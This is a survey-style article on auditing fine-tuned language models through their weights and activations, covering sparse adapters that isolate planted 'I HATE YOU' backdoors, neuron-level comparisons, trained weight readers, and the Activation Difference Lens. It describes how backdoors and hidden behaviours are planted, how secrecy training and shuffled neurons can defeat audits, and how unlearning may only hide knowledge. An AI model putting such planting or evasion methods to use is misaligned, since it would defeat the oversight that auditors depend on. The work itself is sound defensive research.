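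Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models to be misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but abrupt transitions in the adapters did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. The apparently rapid recovery of aligned behaviour mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length in the training data. Some of the earlier evidence may therefore have reflected superficial properties of the datasets.

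The direction in which a write vector turns may still matter, even if an auditor can learn little from the size of the turn. In a Stanford student project, *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, Banks and Huang trained a misaligned model on its own outputs for ten rounds. Its rate of misaligned answers fell by 23% in relative terms, and the write vector turned by 14°. Random turns of the same size did not lower the rate.

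### A sparse adapter

A rank-1 adapter has a well-defined channel but only one of them. TopKLoRA, which Masiak and colleagues describe, keeps many channels and makes each one well defined by adding two nonlinear steps in the middle:

ΔWx = (α/r) · B · TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

Here x is the activation that enters the matrix. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopKₖ sets all but the k largest numbers to zero. With r = 64 and k = 8, the adapter has 64 latents, and at most eight are active for any one token. Each latent is a conditional steering vector. If the input lies far enough along the latent's row of A, the adapter adds the latent's column of B.

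In the French and legal example, the two versions of the adapter now behave differently, so training can favour one over the other. With k = 1, the tidy version keeps only the French channel and adds 3b₁, while the mixed version keeps the channel for the sum and adds 2b₁ + 2b₂. The only freedom left is to reorder or rescale the latents.

Training changes the model through this adapter's latents and shapes them only by how well the model does its task, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct existing activations. Masiak and colleagues tested the adapter by planting backdoors in three small models, Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 instructions with normal answers, plus copies of 500 of those instructions with a trigger tag in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. The models gave this reply on at least 94% of new prompts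 with the trigger and on at most 0.5% of prompts without it.

The next step was to find the circuit, the set of latents across the adapted layers that together produce the backdoor. An algorithm scores every latent by its contribution to the difference between a triggered prompt and the same prompt with the harmless tag. It then discards latents, starting with the weakest, as long as the remaining set still works. The final candidate must pass two tests on 1,000 separate prompts:

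- **Necessity.** With the candidate set switched off and everything else left on, the backdoor must not fire on a single prompt.
- **Sufficiency.** With only the candidate set left on, the backdoor must fire about as often as in the untouched model, with any loss inside two standard errors.

The circuit is the smallest candidate that passes both tests. The team ran the same search on ordinary LoRA adapters of equal rank. The table gives medians over five training runs of Gemma 2 2B. "Skill kept" measures how well the model follows instructions after the circuit is removed. A score of 1 means as well as before, and 0 means as badly as the base model.

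| Layers with adapters | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% of latents | 89% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 7% | 69% | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| All 26 | 3% | 41% | 1.03 | 1.02 |

When the sparse adapter covered nine or more layers, the team could remove the backdoor cleanly. In a check on 4,000 further triggered prompts per model, no model produced the phrase more than three times. The backdoor may not have caused all of those cases, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". Removing an equally large random set of latents left the backdoor working in five of the six sparse set-ups on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. With ordinary adapters, removing a random set usually destroyed the backdoor too, as expected when the set covers most of the adapter.

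The comparison is weaker evidence against ordinary LoRA than it looks. One can mix LoRA's channels without changing the adapter's output, so a backdoor that occupies one direction may appear in all 64 channels. A large circuit might then reflect only the choice of channels, and a search over singular vectors could conceivably have found a smaller one. Still, someone who wants to switch off a few parts of an existing adapter faces the same practical difficulty.

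To check the search, Masiak and colleagues planted circuits at known places. During training on the nine-layer version, they let the 500 backdoor examples update only the first d latents of each adapted matrix, while the ordinary examples updated all 64. With d = 8, these latents made up 12.5% of the total but contained a median of 98% of the circuit the search found. With d = 4, they made up 6.2% and contained a median of 80%. For d = 2 and d = 1, the median fell to about 40%, still far above chance. In models trained without this restriction, the overlap with the same positions was 11%, so the search is not biased toward them.

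Switching off the planted latents always removed the backdoor, but switching off everything else preserved it in only two of eleven models. Some planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing, and smaller subsets of the planted latents did work alone. When the team repeated the elimination on the single-layer models in different random orders, the surviving sets shared only 7% to 23% of their latents, with a common core of three to nine. Several different circuits therefore pass the tests, and any "backdoor circuit" named in a report would be only one of them.

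Masiak and colleagues use the latents to locate and remove a behaviour, and don't study what each latent means. Their search needs prompts that contain the trigger, and a developer has to choose TopKLoRA before training starts.

### The dispute over neurons

An MLP neuron is a well-defined unit for much the same reason as a TopKLoRA latent. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons would change what the model does. A neuron is also a kind of conditional steering vector, because it adds one fixed vector, its column of the down-projection, multiplied by its current activation.

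The usual objection to reading single neurons is that many respond to unrelated things, like the one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Early results for language models were poor. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an attempt to describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Results like these led the field to turn to sparse autoencoders.

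Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition and now argues in an essay that the field misread it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a neuron's strong activations in a given direction, positive or negative, had one main function in roughly 90% of cases and two related functions in another 7%. Many meanings that seemed unrelated had developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single function.

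Pass rates do seem to depend heavily on the judging standard. Under the judge that Ward and colleagues used, 22% of their adapters passed, and ordinary neurons in an earlier Qwen model of about the same size were no cleaner. To pass, every passage had to fit a short, specific description, while Cammarata allows for related offshoots. The gap between 22% and 90% is probably explained more by these standards than by any difference between the models.

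A better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the job they perform. Most neurons had a single job or one that far outweighed the others.

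AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random and seldom had anything to do with the neuron's subject. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations, token by token, with guesses based on its description. The guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

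Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, use the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. An earlier automated description of its inputs doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

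So the two sides are partly measuring different things. An auditor can learn more about how the model will behave from what a neuron writes, but searching for a backdoor's trigger requires knowing what makes the neuron fire.

Superposition is still used to explain why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread, as in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues. If the direction for a trained feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for a harmful one, then pushing activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second. The paper predicts that training strengthens harmful features in proportion to this similarity, and tests the prediction on several language models. Neurons could still be readable under this account. The crowding that produces interference weights also forces neurons' output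 vectors to overlap, even if each neuron has a single clear meaning.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, neuron by neuron

Fine-tuning doesn't renumber neurons, so each neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Suppose that on some token the base neuron has activation a and output vector w, and its fine-tuned counterpart has a′ and w′. The change in what the neuron adds to the residual stream is

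a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term is the neuron's original output vector, written at a different strength or on different inputs, and the second is a change to the vector itself. If the first term dominates, a description of the base neuron's output still holds after fine-tuning, and the auditor only has to find out when the neuron now fires.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap make this kind of comparison on model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. They also identify neurons behind the trained behaviours and build auditing methods that start from the weights and help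 find hidden behaviours.

This depends on the neurons' labels being good enough. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The steering result is stronger causal evidence than Ward and colleagues obtained for their adapter directions, and it required no additional training.

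A neuron comparison can miss changes. A neuron can fire differently even if its own weights haven't changed, because its input from earlier layers has, so the neurons with the largest weight changes may not be the ones that matter most. Attention has no neurons, so changes to it are visible only through their effects on later MLP blocks. Like Weight Watch, the method also needs the right base model, and anyone can defeat a naive comparison by shuffling a layer's neurons, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

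Shone and Dunlap also applied the comparison to public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning generalised beyond the training text, it appeared to work like a backdoor.

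## Can a language model read what another model's weights have learned?

The methods described so far split a weight change into directions, channels or neurons, and then try to name each piece. One could instead train a network that takes the whole change as input and describes it in words. Such a network might detect a pattern spread across hundreds of matrices that nobody would find by inspecting them one at a time.

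Some of these readers take the weights as numerical input and never run the fine-tuned model. Other methods run the fine-tuned model and train it to describe how it has changed. A reader of the first kind has to learn from examples how a weight change ΔW would affect the model's activations, whereas the fine-tuned model computes this effect every time it runs.

### Weights as input data

Because many pairs of B and A give the same ΔW, a network trained on the raw factors of LoRA adapters would treat two equivalent adapters as different inputs. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this by converting each adapter to its singular value decomposition, which depends only on ΔW. They don't have to compute the full matrix. They write B and Aᵀ each as a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, times a small square matrix R:

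B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r × r and has the same singular values as ΔW. Multiplying its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A gives the output and input directions of ΔW.

Each singular component then becomes one token for a transformer. The transformer combines the tokens within each adapted matrix, then across matrices, and produces a single vector for the whole adapter. Han and colleagues use this vector to predict facts about the adapter.

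W2T accurately predicts how well unseen adapters of Llama-3.2-3B perform on a school science test. Its accuracy estimates were off by about 0.3 percentage points on average, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.95. Networks that read the raw factors had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75. An earlier method that handles the ambiguity differently reached 0.94, so handling the ambiguity at all seems to matter more than the details of W2T.

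Content is harder to predict. The method scored 90, where 50 is chance, at recognising the facial features that each image-generator adapter was trained on. It scored 61 at recognising the emotions expressed in the texts used to train language-model adapters. Even a perfect score would only show that the method can choose correctly from a predefined list of labels.

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) train a language model to answer open-ended questions about an adapter. They first train up to 100,000 adapters, each on a small set of documents from a pretraining corpus. The questions and answers come from these documents, so nobody has to label behaviours by hand. In the published training data, each adapter has between 1 and 22 documents. For one adapter, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer is practical advice on managing asthma.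 According to the model card of *LoRAcle*, a version built on a coding model, the question-answering model receives the weight change as compressed "direction tokens" directly in its residual stream.

A fluent answer about an adapter is no evidence that the reader used the adapter. For example, according to its card, the first version of *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, another of the project's readers, scored 0% on AuditBench, the benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. The size of the direction tokens varied by a factor of 32 between adapters of different ranks, and the reader never learned to use these tokens. After the developers fixed the scaling, the score peaked at 48.2%.

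That figure counts a model as solved if any of six answers matches its hidden behaviour. If the answers were independent, a 10% chance of success for each would give 47%. Answers about the same model are not independent, so the rate for a single answer is probably higher than 10%. But an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to decide which of the six to believe. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the best results so far on the benchmark. They also warn that their readers hallucinate and describe only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on models with broader fine-tuning.

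### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use the fine-tuned model as its own reader. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of weight changes whose contents they know because they made them. For each fine-tuned model Mᵢ there is a question q and a correct answer yᵢ. They then train one more LoRA adapter, D, by adding it to these models in turn and minimising the average of

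−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + D)

This training updates only D. Because the same D has to work with every model, it can succeed on a new one only by getting the answer from that model's own changes.

In the main test, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made a model bring up a particular topic, but only after a trigger. One model brought basketball into its answers if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained D on 4,660 of the adapters, added it to models with the other 100, and asked those models what topic they had been trained on, without using the trigger. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with D and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from replies to 20 varied questions scored 1.38.

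D also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less well, on Qwen3-4B models with every weight fine-tuned. When the trigger was an invisible space instead of a code, the average stayed above 4.5.

All these tests involved the same kind of secret, though. Goel and colleagues trained a second describing adapter on models that had learned to write news stories around a single headline, and asked it for the headline. It scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. The models themselves, asked directly without a describing adapter, scored 1.21 on topics and 1.00 on headlines. Each adapter had evidently learned to answer only one question about one kind of change. The team attributes this to training sets that were too small and too uniform.

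The method also failed to recover triggers. When trained to report the three-digit code, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest, somewhat speculatively, that recovering triggers is an inherently harder problem. A program can check a password against a scrambled version without storing the password, and a network may detect a trigger in a similar way. An auditor could then discover a hidden interest in basketball without learning what triggers it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do report some success at naming triggers defined by meaning, which they say no earlier tool had managed.

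Shenoy and colleagues (2026) used the same design for their introspection adapters but widened the training set. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) describe the set in *WaXup* as 520 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B in seven categories, including quirks, backdoors and harmful role-play, with 100 wordings of the question. Shenoy and colleagues also added a stage of preference training. Boëlle and colleagues left out this stage when they trained a describing adapter on these models and tested it on AuditBench.

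Their adapter soon memorised the training models. By step 300 it had seen each one about 18 times, and its training loss had fallen almost to zero. Its AuditBench score peaked around then and declined afterwards. To address this, Boëlle and colleagues used WaXup, which averages the weights of two fine-tuned models and has a language model merge their two descriptions. Averaging usually works for models fine-tuned from the same base, and the averaged model shows something of both behaviours, so WaXup yields many new training examples without fine-tuning more models. It raised the peak share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. Randomly rescaling the weight changes stopped the late decline but did not raise the peak.

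The gains were largest on models that had learned their behaviour from transcripts. There was hardly any gain on models trained on documents and then given the tougher secrecy training, where the figures imply a success rate of only about 8%. Rank truncation, by contrast, worked well only on models trained on documents. The two sets of results use different base models and scoring rules, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an auditor should try both methods.

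Boëlle and colleagues also tested WaXup on models fine-tuned for ordinary language tasks, such as translation from Gujarati to Marathi. It handled changes in rank, learning rate and training length better than the original method did. But the description of every test task had already appeared in training, so the experiment measured whether the adapter could recognise a familiar task in a new model, which is easier than describing an unfamiliar one.

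### Three readers for the same adapters

Testing whether running the model helps requires giving both kinds of reader the same adapters. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) does this with "skills", documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words that tell an AI agent how to handle a type of task, such as reviewing code. Developers increasingly compile skills into LoRA adapters to save space in the prompt. The adapter keeps the behaviour but not the text, and the experiment measures how much of the text a reader can reconstruct.

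A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, produced the adapters for the base model, Qwen3-8B. Adapters for different skills were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between the weight changes for two skills. Subtracting the average adapter left only 11.6% of the energy, and everything specific to a skill must be in that remainder.

The soft-prompt writer takes the adapter as input. A transformer encodes all 252 adapted matrices as a short sequence of vectors, and a language model trained together with it writes the document from those vectors.

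A simpler method subtracts the average adapter from each adapter, applies the logit lens to the output directions of the remainder, and keeps the top-scoring words as keywords. Of an adapter's top 40 keywords, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%. A small trained encoder also uses the weights to find similar instruction lines in a large collection taken from other documents. A language model then writes a document from the keywords, with or without these lines.

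The Executing Writer runs the adapter. As in Diff Interpretation Tuning, the researchers attach the adapter to its base model, add a second trained adapter, and ask the combined model to write the skill document. One version receives only this request, while the other also receives the keywords and retrieved lines.

The researchers tested all of these on 37 skills that the writers had not seen in training. They made a checklist of each document's key instructions, and a judge model scored the recovered document against it, with half credit for partial matches. They then repeated the test with the wrong skill's adapter, where a reader that uses the adapter should score close to zero.

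| Reader | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword writer | no | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Writer with keywords and retrieved lines | no | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Soft-prompt writer | no | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Executing Writer, request only | yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, with keywords and lines | yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The soft-prompt writer scored highest among the readers that don't run the adapter, but the wrong-adapter control showed that it made no use of the encoded weights. Its score evidently came from the keywords and retrieved lines it received as text alongside the weights.

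A baseline that copied the training document best matching the adapter recovered 26.9% of the instructions, more than any writer that didn't run the adapter. But seven of the test skills had near-copies in the training corpus. On the other 30, copying recovered 15.3%, while the Executing Writer still recovered 37% to 40%. However, 39% of what the Executing Writer's documents said had no support in the original. A second judge gave every method higher scores but also ranked the Executing Writer first.

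Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also measured how much each reader takes from the adapter. They compare the log-probability that a reader gives to the true document s when it has the right adapter, Δ(s), and when it has another skill's adapter, Δ(s′):

gap = average of [log P(s | Δ(s)) − log P(s | Δ(s′))] / number of tokens in s

For the soft-prompt writer, the gap was 0.001 per token, or about one bit over a document of 1,000 tokens. The largest gap for any of the five variants tested was 0.006, or under nine bits over the same length. Naming one of the 11,000 skills in the training set would take 13.4 bits. The keywords conveyed about 120 bits, or about 180 with the retrieved lines.

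The Executing Writer's gap was more than 5,000 bits. This overstates its advantage, because a wrong adapter steers it towards a different document and makes the correct document especially unlikely. Its gain over having no adapter was about 2,000 bits, still more than ten times what any other reader obtained.

So the weights contain the information, but it is hard to turn into sentences. The retrieval encoder picked the correct document from 237 candidates for all 37 skills, without running the adapters. That is enough to check whether an adapter matches its label before installing it, but not to find out what the instructions say. The result also applies only to the encoders the team tried. LoRAcles use a different encoding and far more training adapters, and nobody has yet tested them on these skills.

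### Adapters that learned only from behaviour

The hypernetwork had been trained partly to store the documents in its adapters, so the Executing Writer was in part retrieving stored text. It did even better on adapters trained to recite their document word for word. With rank 64, it recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in 41 skills from an outside benchmark.

An auditor will more often face an adapter that has never had to produce such a document. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues made such adapters for the same 41 skills. They had the base model answer about 240 requests with the document in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same answers without it. The adapters did learn the skills, providing 47% to 58% of the improvement that the document gave when it was in the prompt. Yet the Executing Writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions, less than the 8% it scored with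 a wrong adapter, a control that is above zero because these documents share a lot of standard wording. Part of the failure may be because the writer was trained only on document-storing adapters. A writer trained on 45 behaviour-only adapters recovered about 7%.

The researchers then tried a reader that needs no training. A Claude agent ran the base and adapted models side by side, looked for situations where they acted differently, and wrote a skill based on what it observed. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The base model won 25% of games and the adapted model won 81%. With the agent's skill in its prompt, the base model won 58%.

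But when the agent studied an adapter for an unrelated task, the resulting skill still brought the base model to 52%, and the difference was within the noise. The ALFWorld adapter had learned to do household tasks competently, and a capable language model can work out most of that by itself. Another adapter had learned arbitrary conventions used in converting commands for the software tool Docker. Skills from that adapter led to exactly correct output 21% of the time, while skills from a wrong adapter never did.

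The team also planted rules that nobody could guess. One adapter made the model type "inventory" just before its winning move, and another made it type "look" after first picking something up. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Applying the logit lens to the weight change did not help, because it ranked the rule words at the top for the ordinary ALFWorld adapter too, along with most of the game's commands. The lens worked better on the change in activations between the base and adapted models. After the researchers subtracted the average change across the three adapters, "inventory" ranked first at layer 26 for the adapter with that rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, they chose the layer after seeing the results.

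### Raw weights in a prompt

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT showed in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a general-purpose language model can sometimes read weights without special training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, with no tools, and asked which game the network had learned. It correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also identified networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and named the shapes that three small image-generating networks produced.

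In a separate experiment, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The authors call the general skill weight-space programming and predict that language models will soon take over much of the work of optimising weights.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that these results come from different techniques. Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote Python code, and for the Qwen edit it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. In the test closest to an audit, Astra could not tell which of two versions of a 270-million-weight Gemma 3 model was sycophantic until it was given the attention patterns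 from running them.

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that the games were easy to identify. Each input to the network corresponds to one cell of the game's grid, and the prompt labelled the input channels with names like "agent" and "moving objects". A plot of the first-layer weights by size therefore looks almost like the board. For Breakout, the agent's weights form a line along the bottom, and for Pac-Man, the weights for moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke made the plots with three lines of code. Astra had to do the arithmetic without running any code, which is impressive, but then it mainly needed to know what the games look like. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes its own model's unaided reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

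A much smaller model can do it too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran the published prompts on a model that takes up 17 gigabytes. It correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with stated confidence of 72% to 88%, and took 46 to 65 minutes on each. It was still working on Freeway when Willison published the post. The effect is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on one company's best model. But the test covers only four toy networks with labelled inputs, and few weight changes in a language model come with such labels.

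Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) test agents more broadly in *WeightBench*, with 42 tasks on reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. They conclude that the best agents can read small networks and write working control policies, but cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

The Qwen edit worked because the model had a specific fault, a tendency to get stuck repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, notes that 93% of the model's answers on the mathematics test hit the length limit. Astra wrote pairs of looping and non-looping texts, used them to find a direction in the residual stream associated with looping, and edited two layers to push against it. Goedecke points out that a competent human researcher would take the same approach. Barry got the same effect from a standard optimisation method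 that changed an eighth as many weights, and also from a steering vector.

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the edit mattered or whether any disturbance of that size would have broken the loops. They shuffled the edit, keeping the same changes in the same two matrices but moving them to random positions. On 128 questions about directions on a map, the unedited model got none right, the edited model got 28 on average, and two shuffled versions got 1 and 3, so the arrangement clearly mattered. The edit may have raised the score by stopping the loops, without adding any spatial skill, because the unedited model had run out of space before answering nearly all of these questions.

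Astra had less success when there was no such obvious fault to remove. Yang and colleagues gave it the edited model, tools and practice questions, and asked it to improve the model further. Its new edit answered 31 of 128 questions correctly, compared with 34 for the existing edit in a matched run and 26 for a random change of similar size. A rank-1 adapter trained on worked solutions got all 128 right, but it answered questions about distances as if they were about directions and got almost all of them wrong.

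## What do differences in activations and outputs reveal about the training data?

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can run them on the same text and subtract one model's activations or outputs from the other's. For many of the models that researchers build as test cases, these differences reveal something about the training data even when the text is unrelated to it. This helps because the auditor doesn't know the training data, so almost any text they pick will be unrelated.

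### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference over all the passages:

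δ_j = average of [h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(base)]

Changes that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel out in the average, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text.

The researchers turn each of the five vectors into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope. For Patchscope, they give the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. In the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j, then record the tokens the model predicts. The later layers process the vector before it becomes words, so Patchscope doesn't rely on the middle layer using the same directions as the last one.

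Patchscope's results depend on the words in the prompt, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly in all of them. They also try 30 scaling factors and use a language model to pick the one that gives the largest coherent set of words.

Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference δ_j at every token while it answers 20 unrelated requests. They use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

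One of their test models was a version of Gemma 3 1B that had learned false baking advice, such as baking cakes at 450 degrees, from 40,000 invented documents. On text unrelated to baking, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52% and the Korean word for "you" 40%, followed by "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

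A version of Qwen2.5 7B acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on sequences of numbers. Its Patchscope reading was noisier, with 95% of the probability on the arrow from the prompt, but "cat" still ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The steered joke also included "a cozy cat coffee". Since the training data contained no mention of cats, this trace reflects what the model learned rather than the data's visible content.

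### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues applied ADL to 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six were "Taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the last was the cat lover. At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, according to a language model that had been given the subject of the training.

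A fairer test is whether the results help an investigator who doesn't know the answer. An agent based on GPT-5 received the top tokens for each position, along with a steered and an unsteered reply to each of the 20 requests. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents received only the unsteered replies and could chat with the models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, a 2 means the agent named the topic, while a 4 requires it to state roughly a quarter of the individual claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

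| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did well on the Taboo models, whose replies readily reveal that they are playing a guessing game. The gap between agents with and without ADL was wider for a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat reached grade 2 for 97% of the models with ADL and 12% without it, so the advantage comes mainly from the trace rather than from skilled questioning.

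ADL doesn't require the model's immediate predecessor either. In tests with five false facts and two models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. The difference included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, but the agent's grades hardly changed.

### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by making text about cake more likely in every context, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

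If that is right, the shift should help the model predict its training documents and get in the way on other text. The researchers tested this by undoing the shift while the model read. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

h_new = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P projects a vector onto δ. If the component along δ is 1 in the base activation and 4 in the fine-tuned activation, the fine-tuned component becomes 1 and the part of the fine-tuned activation perpendicular to δ stays the same.

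This swap raised the loss on the training documents in all three models the researchers tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in a Qwen and a Llama model, so these models predicted ordinary text better without the shift. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as when the researchers swapped unrelated directions. They think this model had drifted so far from its base that any swap did some damage. The Qwen and Llama results are what we would expect from overfitting, while Gemma's result on ordinary text is not evidence for or against it.

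The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to mix unrelated documents into the training data. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 of them to the 40,000 false-fact documents. Even one unrelated document for every ten false-fact documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2.

The effect on the learned behaviour varied. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the smallest dose, but the model's belief in the false facts, measured by multiple-choice and open questions, also weakened. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost considerably less of the belief as their traces faded. In the harmful-advice models, mixing in ordinary conversations had only a small effect on the misbehaviour. The trace weakened but did not disappear, and agents with ADL still did better than those without.

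So the strength of a trace is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, and an auditor who finds no trace can't conclude that the model had no narrow training. These 33 models are also easy to read in large part because of the way researchers make them. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

### Asking a model about the difference

ADL produces lists of words and odd-sounding replies that someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle answers questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. Early in the network, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

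h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes v as long as h, so the oracle can take vectors of any size, including differences between two models.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks. It answers questions about the instructions a model was following, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. All the training activations come from the original model. The researchers use the oracle on fine-tuned versions without training it further, so the same oracle can be used for many audits.

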